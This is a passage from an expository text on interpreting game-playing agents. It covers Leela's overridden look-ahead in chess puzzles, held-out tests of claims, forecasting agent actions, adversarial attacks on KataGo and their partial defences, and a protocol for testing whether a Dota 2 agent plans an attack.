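The results on the forgotten puzzles were similar to those on the solved puzzles, though somewhat weaker. The target square of the third move again had an outsized effect in the middle and later layers. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on the solved puzzles. Probes of an untrained network were also less accurate on the forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap probably comes from the puzzles themselves.

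The probe starts from the square where the correct first move lands. In a solved puzzle that square comes from the network's own move, but in a forgotten one the researcher has to supply it, so somebody who didn't know the solution couldn't find it with this probe alone.

Setting the same weight in layer 12 to zero again lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, this did more than zeroing the head's 4,095 other weights together. In one mate in two, it took the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%:

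$$\ln\frac{0.058}{0.942} - \ln\frac{0.010}{0.990} = -2.79 - (-4.60) = 1.81$$

(Sandmann and colleagues give 1.79, presumably because they started from unrounded probabilities.) The odds of the correct move became about six times worse. The same reduction would take a move from 50% to 14%. So the link from the third move to the first substantially raised the odds of the correct move in this position. But the network chose the same move with or without the link, because another move already had a much higher probability.

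A stricter version of the experiment used puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still the first choice at layer 13. Cutting this one link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them. In those cases, at least, the network's temporary preference for the correct move depended on the third move, so luck and a general tendency to favor captures don't fully explain it.

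Sandmann and colleagues conclude that look-ahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles and that something later overrides it. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step, so the override mostly happens in the one remaining step, which processes each square separately.

### Two judgements that disagree

The network also has an output that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Sandmann and colleagues ran the network on the position after the correct move and on the position after the move the network had chosen. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimate was more favorable after the correct move.

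This shows that the network can identify the better position when given it as input, but not that it had already done so while choosing its move, because the comparison runs the network again on each of two new boards. A program that made this comparison for every legal move would be searching one move ahead.

In the queen sacrifice puzzle, the network estimated a 12.3% chance of winning and an 82.3% chance of losing on the original board. It estimated a certain win after the sacrifice and a 99.2% chance of losing after the move it preferred. If the network had fully worked out the mate in its first pass, we would expect a high estimate for the original board. Two other forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues describe in detail show the same jump, from a winning chance of under 5% to about 98%. Either the network had computed enough to rate the right move highly without establishing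 that it wins, or something overrides the value estimate too. The claim that the network "computes the correct tactical solution" is therefore a little strong, at least for these examples.

### What it means for a move to depend on a plan

Even with that caveat, forgotten puzzles show that information can be both decodable and used, by the usual standard, without the network playing the right move. A probe could decode the third move from the hidden state, and interfering with that state changed the probability of the right move in the predicted direction, but the network still played a different move.

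Intervening on the hidden state tests whether information influences a decision. Whether that information determines the decision depends on what other influences there are and how strong they are. Researchers can miss this if they test only cases where the agent behaves as the decoded plan suggests. For example, Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles the network solved. This was sensible, because they needed to know which line to look for, but it meant their results couldn't show how often the network acts on its look-ahead.

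A plan decoded from an agent's hidden state is evidence about what the agent will do. A forecast based on that plan still needs checking against what the agent actually does, including in cases where it doesn't follow the plan.

### Steering against safe play

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers have a general preference for safe play. To measure this, they used Stockfish 8's scores for features such as king safety and threats, as McGrath and colleagues had. They didn't train probes for the features. For each layer, they calculated how much a feature would change on average if that layer chose the move:

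$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ assigns to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much that move changes the feature, where a positive change is better for the player. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 0.5 and a sacrifice worsens it by 1. A layer that assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20% has a preference of 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. With probabilities of 30% and 70%, the preference is 0.15 − 0.7 = −0.55.

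Early and middle layers put more weight on threatening the opponent and exposing its king, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This shift might be unrelated to the forgotten moves, so they tried to reverse it. Using positions from general play rather than puzzles, they found the direction in the hidden state that most increases each preference, then pushed the hidden state the opposite way for the features that reflect caution. The best edit was at layer 13, just before the output, and made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved in the broad sample from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than random pushes produced. With the same edit, the network solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they hadn't used to choose the edit.

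This is good evidence that caution contributes to the forgetting. It is less clear that the edit works by releasing a solution the network had already found. In the broad sample, the edited network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 450 of the 1,140 puzzles the network failed were forgotten and about 690 were never solved. In the second group, the layer readings detected no solution to release. The winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so making the network less cautious will lead it to some winning moves whether or not it had looked ahead. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles is consistent with caution overriding a solution the network had found, but the winning moves in those puzzles also start with a higher probability, so a smaller increase is enough for the network to choose them.

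The edit let the network solve 519 puzzles it had failed before, but also made it fail 129 it had previously solved. Caution presumably helps more often in ordinary games than in puzzles. Most of the forgetting happens in the last layer, but that layer also adds about 600 rating points to the network's play, enough to score around 97% against layer 13.

### A failure of the network or of its training

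Leela's network learns to imitate a search, but this doesn't explain why it forgets these moves, because the search almost always picks them. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training on each forgotten puzzle. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move.

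The rare positions where the network makes mistakes probably never came up in training. The researchers suggest that the network learned a preference that is right in most positions and applies it even in these, where it is wrong. This fits the evidence, although training might also improve a network of limited size in common positions by making it worse in rare ones, even if some of the rare ones came up in training.

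The full program mostly recovers, because its search tries the sacrifice and evaluates the result. On forgotten puzzles, it needs more search when the last layer guides it than when layer 13 does. On puzzles the network already solves, it needs less search with the last layer.

Sandmann and colleagues list several limits of their study. They don't know how the network implements its preference for safe play, only that counteracting it changes the result. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the interventions on just one. Stockfish's features are proxies for whatever the network represents, and they score only the position directly after a move. A sacrifice scores badly on them until its follow-up is played, so a network that prefers safety would look much the same as one that gives too little weight to later moves.

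## Testing claims against behaviour not used to form them

Sandmann and colleagues found Leela's forgotten puzzles by testing the look-ahead claim on positions that the original study had filtered out. Such behaviour is held-out, meaning that nobody had used it to form the claim, train the probe or set its thresholds. But some held-out behaviour is so similar to what the researcher has already seen that almost any claim would pass a test on it, so passing is only weak evidence for the claim.

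### Four kinds of held-out behaviour

New games of the same kind as the old ones are the weakest test of a claim. They can show that a probe memorised particular games, but they repeat the coincidences in the originals. The CoinRun agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* was running to the end of the level rather than to the coin. New levels with the coin at the far end would not have revealed this, however many were used.

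Playing new opponents tests a claim more thoroughly, because they lead the agent into positions that rarely come up in self-play. The match against OG tested OpenAI Five's decoders in this way. A recent example comes from Go, where two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, was given a two-stone head start against the Go program KataGo and won 2–1. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones. The result doesn't show which of KataGo's judgements were wrong, because Shin was trying to win rather than to test a claim. Three games are also a small sample, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with that handicap.

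Researchers can test a claim directly by building levels or positions where it and a rival explanation predict different behaviour. Examples are the CoinRun levels with the coin moved, Pong with an invisible opponent, and the constructed Hex positions. The weakness is that somebody has to think of the rival explanation first.

The most demanding tests use situations outside the agent's training, such as boards larger than any it has seen or opponents trained specifically to beat it. If the agent copes with them, its knowledge extends beyond familiar positions. Failures are harder to interpret, because a strange enough input can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested.

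| Held-out behaviour | Example | What a success helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| New games of the same kind | CoinRun levels with the coin at the end | The probe memorised particular games |
| New opponents | OpenAI Five against OG | The claim holds only in self-play |
| Levels built to separate explanations | CoinRun levels with the coin elsewhere | One particular rival explanation |
| Situations outside training | Attackers trained against KataGo | The knowledge covers only familiar positions |

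The table lists the tests roughly in order of difficulty, but the hardest test isn't always the most useful. A level built from familiar parts is usually best for finding out what an agent has learned, because a failure there has fewer possible explanations. Situations outside training are better for finding out how far that knowledge extends.

### Scoring a forecast

A researcher who knows what an agent plans should be able to forecast what it will do, and the forecast has to be specific enough that it could turn out wrong. OpenAI Five's decoders produce a number that mixes how likely an attack is with how soon it would come, which is awkward to check. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* instead uses the probability that an event happens within a fixed number of steps. The paper notes that a discounted sum of future events can exceed 1, so such a sum can't be a probability.

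The researcher should fix the lead time before scoring predictions, for example by asking at each moment whether the hero will begin an attack 30 to 60 seconds later. They should also count correctly predicted attacks rather than correct predictions at each moment. OpenAI Five takes about 7.5 steps a second, so predicting the same attack at every step for 30 seconds would otherwise count as 225 correct predictions.

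False alarms matter as well as missed attacks, because a teammate who responds to a false alarm goes to the wrong place. Chung and colleagues warn that in other uses, a false alarm could lead someone to shut down an agent that wasn't about to do anything wrong.

Some false alarms may be accurate reports of plans that the agent then dropped. In the second game against OG, OpenAI Five's decoder stopped predicting an attack on a tower when a defender appeared. But if every failed forecast is excused on the grounds that the agent changed plans, no result can count against the decoder. A reasonable rule is to count abandoned attacks as false alarms, and to check separately whether the predicted probability of an attack fell before the hero turned away.

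A forecast is calibrated if the events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration depends on who is playing, so a forecast that is calibrated in self-play needs to be checked again on other players. The Korea Times reports that Shin started his third game against KataGo with an estimated 99% chance of winning, given his handicap. Yet he had already lost one game with the same handicap, and many experts had said beforehand that a single win would be a success. The 99% presumably estimates how often his side would win if a program played both sides from that position.

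Calibration is also easy to achieve without knowing anything about the agent. If 20% of a hero's walks end in an attack, a forecaster who always says 20% is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting, also rewards forecasts that separate the attacks from the rest:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability for walk $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if an attack followed and 0 if not. Lower is better. In this invented example, 20 of 100 walks end in an attack:

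| Forecaster | Forecasts | Attacks that followed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 20% for all 100 walks | 20 | 0.16 |
| Sees only the board | 60% for 20 walks, 10% for 80 | 12 and 8 | 0.12 |
| Also sees the hidden state | 80% for 20 walks, 5% for 80 | 16 and 4 | 0.07 |

All three forecasters are calibrated. The hidden state accounts for the drop from 0.12 to 0.07. Almost half of the total improvement over the base rate, from 0.16 to 0.07, comes from information that anyone could read off the board, so reporting only the total would overstate what the hidden state adds.

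### Forecasts from plans and from simulations

In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger compare forecasters with different kinds of access to an agent. They trained four agents on Sokoban. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly, meaning they learn a model of the game and try out moves in it before acting. MuZero uses a hand-written tree search, like AlphaZero's, while Thinker learns how to use its model. The other two agents are DRC and IMPALA, and IMPALA is the only one of the four that doesn't plan.

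For each agent, a separate network had to predict the next five actions, and it scored only if it got all five right. The baseline version saw the current board and the agent's current action. Other versions also received something from inside the agent:

- For MuZero, this was the line of play that its search had visited most.
- For Thinker, it was all the lines that the agent had tried in its model.
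- For DRC, it was the hidden state after each internal pass.
- For IMPALA, it was the output of the last convolutional layer.

With 50,000 training examples, accuracy for MuZero rose from 40% to 87%. If mistakes on the five actions were independent, accuracy on each action would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped by a similar amount, while the hidden states of DRC and IMPALA gave only the moderate improvement described earlier. A forecaster can use a plan written as a list of moves much more easily than one it has to extract from a hidden state. However, MuZero searches again before every move, so it doesn't always follow the sequence of moves it preferred earlier.

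The comparison may be unfair to DRC, because the DRC agent may have had few plans to find. Chung and colleagues trained every agent for 25 million steps, whereas Guez and colleagues had trained theirs for a billion. In the DRC network whose weights Taufeeque and colleagues examined, the mechanism that makes routes compete appeared only after about 19 million steps.

Another way to forecast what an agent will do is to run a copy of it. Chung and colleagues trained a model of Sokoban alongside DRC and IMPALA, let each agent play five steps inside the model, and gave the result to the forecaster. This worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, both for predicting the next actions and for predicting whether the agent would step on a marked square. The model was almost perfect, and the agents always took their most probable action, so the copy behaved nearly the same as the original.

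Since this worked even for IMPALA, an accurate forecast of an agent's play is not in itself evidence that the agent plans.

In practice, simulation needs a good model. Chung and colleagues tested three worse models. One was much smaller, one replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with doing nothing, and one displayed the player up to a step away from its true position. Forecasts of the agent's actions generally lost less accuracy when they were based on explicit plans than on simulation. One likely reason is that a search like MuZero's needs good estimates of reward and value but not a perfect picture of the board, while a simulated agent has to react to that picture. In the smaller model, the agent could push a box through a wall and then had to choose its next move on a board that can't occur in the game. For forecasts about the marked square, neither method was consistently better.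 These results are less certain than the main ones because the researchers trained only one agent of each type in each setting.

A researcher can simulate chess exactly, so running a copy of the agent against a known opponent should predict the agent's behaviour better than most probes. A forecast from the agent's hidden state is more likely to be useful in Dota 2, where the researcher would also have to simulate five human opponents.

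### Explanations that failed on new situations

Many explanations of game agents began with saliency maps, the kind of importance map that failed to reveal the shortcut in Pong. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2020) tested some of these explanations on Atari games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. Saliency maps of trained agents highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agents had learned to recognise tunnels and aim for them.

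If the agents recognise tunnels, the highlight on the saliency map should follow the tunnel wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues tested this in an editable version of the game by moving the tunnel sideways and leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. The highlight didn't reliably follow it. They concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but not establish them. The agents may still recognise tunnels in some places and not others, but that is a much weaker claim than the one people had drawn from the maps.

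Othello-GPT nearly always suggests legal moves, which is some evidence that it keeps track of the board, but a network can pass this test and fail a slightly different one. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such networks are coherent as well as accurate. If two different lists of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, some continuation should be legal after only one of them, and the network's predictions should reflect that.

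These tests separated two networks that look much alike when judged one move at a time. The network trained on randomly generated games did well, while the one trained on championship games did poorly, even though its next moves were usually legal. One plausible reason is that random games reach the same position by many more routes, so memorising typical sequences helps a network less. The results suggest that researchers testing a claim such as "this network represents the board" could usefully add to probing by reaching one position by several routes and checking that the probe's output and the network's play each stay the same.

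### How weak players beat KataGo

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is the best-known example of a superhuman agent that fails on an unusual situation. Like AlphaZero, it combines a network with a tree search. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. A group is safe, or "alive", if it surrounds two separate spaces, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. Judging which groups are alive is basic to the game. KataGo beats every professional on even terms, and its ordinary games would give almost endless support for the claim that it can make this judgement.

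In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. It discovered what they call the cyclic attack, in which the attacker gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it while KataGo misjudges whether the group is in danger.

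The attacker won 97.3% of games against a KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, and could still win when KataGo examined ten million, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and used it to beat several other superhuman programs.

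In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, KataGo's creator David Wu suggests how this could happen. Players use a rule of thumb that an eye is usually false, and won't protect its group, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But in a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false by this rule can be real, and the group lives. Such loops are rare in training, so Wu thinks the network wrongly applies to them what it learned from ordinary groups. He adds that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

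If Wu is right, KataGo resembles the CoinRun agent. In nearly every training game, a rule that works for ordinary groups gives the same answer as a full understanding of which groups are alive, so training did little to make the network learn more than the rule.

### Defences against the attack

After the weakness became public, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from hand-written positions with rings in them. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. Someone who tested it only against that attacker would have concluded that it had learned the concept.

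In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) instead trained new attackers to test KataGo's own defence and two others. In the first of these others, an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. In the second, the researchers replaced the network's convolutional layers, which process the board locally, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The visit counts in the table measure how much KataGo or its replacement searched before each move.

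| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 version) | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

All three attackers used rings, which differed in size and in the shape of the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that human players find these variations about equally easy to handle. The defended networks had apparently learned to handle the particular rings they saw in training rather than rings in general.

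The defences made attacks harder but gave only partial protection. After the nine rounds, another new attacker won 81% of games when the defender made 512 visits per move, but only 4% when it made 4,096. That attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, so at low levels of search the defences could be beaten with relatively little computation.

In one attack on the December 2023 version of KataGo, the attacker set up a position without a ring in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing. KataGo then couldn't recapture, because doing so would have repeated an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, so the failure wasn't due to missing information.

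The transformer's failure suggests that convolution isn't the cause, though many people found that explanation plausible. KataGo's developer had proposed that convolutional layers learn a local method for judging groups, which fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play, since an agent that only plays itself has little incentive to explore strategies that neither side uses.

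*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to doubt that self-play alone explains the vulnerability to the cyclic attack. Ju and colleagues trained two Go networks on a million human games, one purely convolutional and one that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. On 24 existing games by the cyclic attacker, they report an attack probability of 70.44% for the first and 23.91% for the second. So a network trained on human games rather than self-play was still vulnerable. The mixed design seems to help, but Ju and colleagues measured this on old games. KataGo's first defence also did well against the old attacker, so the improvement needs testing against a new one.

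In his interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem remains unsolved. There are too many combinations of ring size, eye shape and neighbouring groups to cover by adding examples. The claim that KataGo knows which groups are alive therefore holds only for the kinds of group that were common in training or that somebody added later. People seem to pick up the general idea from a few examples, but so far there is no sign that KataGo has.

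### Do explanations help people forecast?

An explanation of an agent should help a person predict the agent's behaviour, and testing whether it does is fairer than asking whether the person likes the explanation. Kandul and colleagues (2023), cited by Chung and colleagues, found that people predict other people's performance better than that of artificial agents.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) includes a small forecasting test in MicroRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game in which two sides gather resources, produce units and try to destroy each other. The method describes the game by counts, such as each side's number of long-range units, estimates how a change in one count affects the others, and draws these effects as arrows in a graph. In one position, the arrows ran from blue's barracks to its long-range units, and from those to a reduction in red's heavy units.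 In the play that followed, a long-range unit from that barracks killed a red heavy unit.

Eight experienced players of such games looked at positions and chose, from several options, what would happen a few steps later. Each player did this under two conditions, with different questions in each. With the graph, all eight answers were correct. Four of eight were correct in the comparison condition, where players could look back through earlier positions and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the agent's output.

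The difference is large but is based on very few answers. If each player gave one answer per condition, as the totals suggest, four players did better with the graph and none did worse. Four differences would all be in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say they didn't design it for statistical comparison.

Players with the graph also couldn't look back at earlier positions, so the two conditions differed in more than the explanation. No group made forecasts from the game alone, so the result compares two aids and can't show how much either one helps. SHAP values might even have distracted players who would have done better without them. Players also rated the graphs highly for trust, but trust is worth having only if the forecasts are right, and eight questions are too few to establish that.

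A larger test would show one group the game alone, a second group the game with a real explanation, and a third group the game with an explanation taken from a different agent. The third group matters because any extra diagram may make people look at a position for longer. The test should also include positions where the agent does something unexpected, because experienced players can predict sensible moves without help. An explanation that only makes them more confident in sensible moves would mislead them in cases such as Leela's forgotten puzzles.

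Even a clear success in such a test would not show how the agent chooses its moves. Zhang and colleagues built their graphs from recorded play without examining the network, and they say the graphs are not meant to recover its internal reasoning. When they used a version of the graphs to predict an agent's actions automatically, 86.0% of the predictions were right in a reduced version of MicroRTS, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In CartPole, a simple balancing task, the decision tree did better. A graph like this can be a good summary of what an agent tends to do.

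### A protocol for one claim

Suppose the claim is that a Dota 2 agent, whose hero has just set off across the map, plans to attack the tower. A researcher could test this claim as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **State the claim and a rival.** The claim is that the network represents the coming attack during the walk, and that the hero walks that way because of it. The rival is that the hero heads for the nearest tower after winning a fight, and that nothing about an attack affects its play until it arrives.
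2. **Define the label.** A moment counts as positive if the hero begins to attack this particular tower 30 to 60 seconds later. The researcher keeps only moments when the hero could still reach at least two towers, and counts abandoned attacks as negative.
3. **Divide the games.** One set trains a linear probe, a second sets its threshold, and a third gives the score.
4. **Compare forecasters.** One baseline sees the last minute of observations, and another sees the agent's action probabilities and value estimate. The researcher decides in advance how much better the probe has to be, such as a Brier score at least a fifth lower than either. If it falls short, there is no evidence that the network has forecast the attack, and the test of this probe ends here.
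5. **Change the opponent.** The researcher scores the same probe, without retraining it, on games against human teams.
6. **Build positions that separate the claim from the rival.** In these, the hero has just won a fight, but enemies are waiting behind the nearest tower, A, and a tower further away, B, is undefended. If the hero goes to B while the probe still forecasts A, the probe was reading which tower is nearest. If the hero always goes to A, the positions haven't separated the two explanations and the researcher needs different ones.
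7. **Edit the forecast.** In 200 new positions where the agent normally goes to A, the researcher changes the hidden state at the start of the walk so that the probe reads B, and repeats the edit for the next few seconds. Random changes of the same size serve as a control. The researcher then makes the same edit late, when the hero is standing between the two towers.

The late edit helps the researcher interpret an early edit that has no effect. The network might hold a second copy of the forecast that the early edit missed, and the researcher couldn't tell from that result alone. If the late edit works, it shows that the agent uses what the probe reads, at least at that point.

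| Early edit | Late edit | What it means for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Hero walks to B | Hero attacks B | Supported |
| Hero still walks to A | Hero attacks B | Refuted for this forecast |
| Hero still walks to A | Hero still attacks A | Undecided, since the edit may have missed |
| Hero wanders | Either | Undecided, since the edit spoiled play |

The second row shows the result that would refute the claim. Suppose the late edit switches the attack to B in 75% of positions, compared with 20% for random changes, but the early edit redirects the walk in 22%, compared with 20% for random changes. With 200 positions in each group, the two-point gap has a standard error of about four points, so a large effect on the walk is very unlikely. As the rival explanation predicts, the forecast would then affect which tower the hero attacks once it arrives, but not where it walks.

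The researcher should count all 200 positions, including any where the hero does not follow its own forecast. If the result falls in the first row, the agent has a plan that guides its walk, though it may not have chosen A by search.
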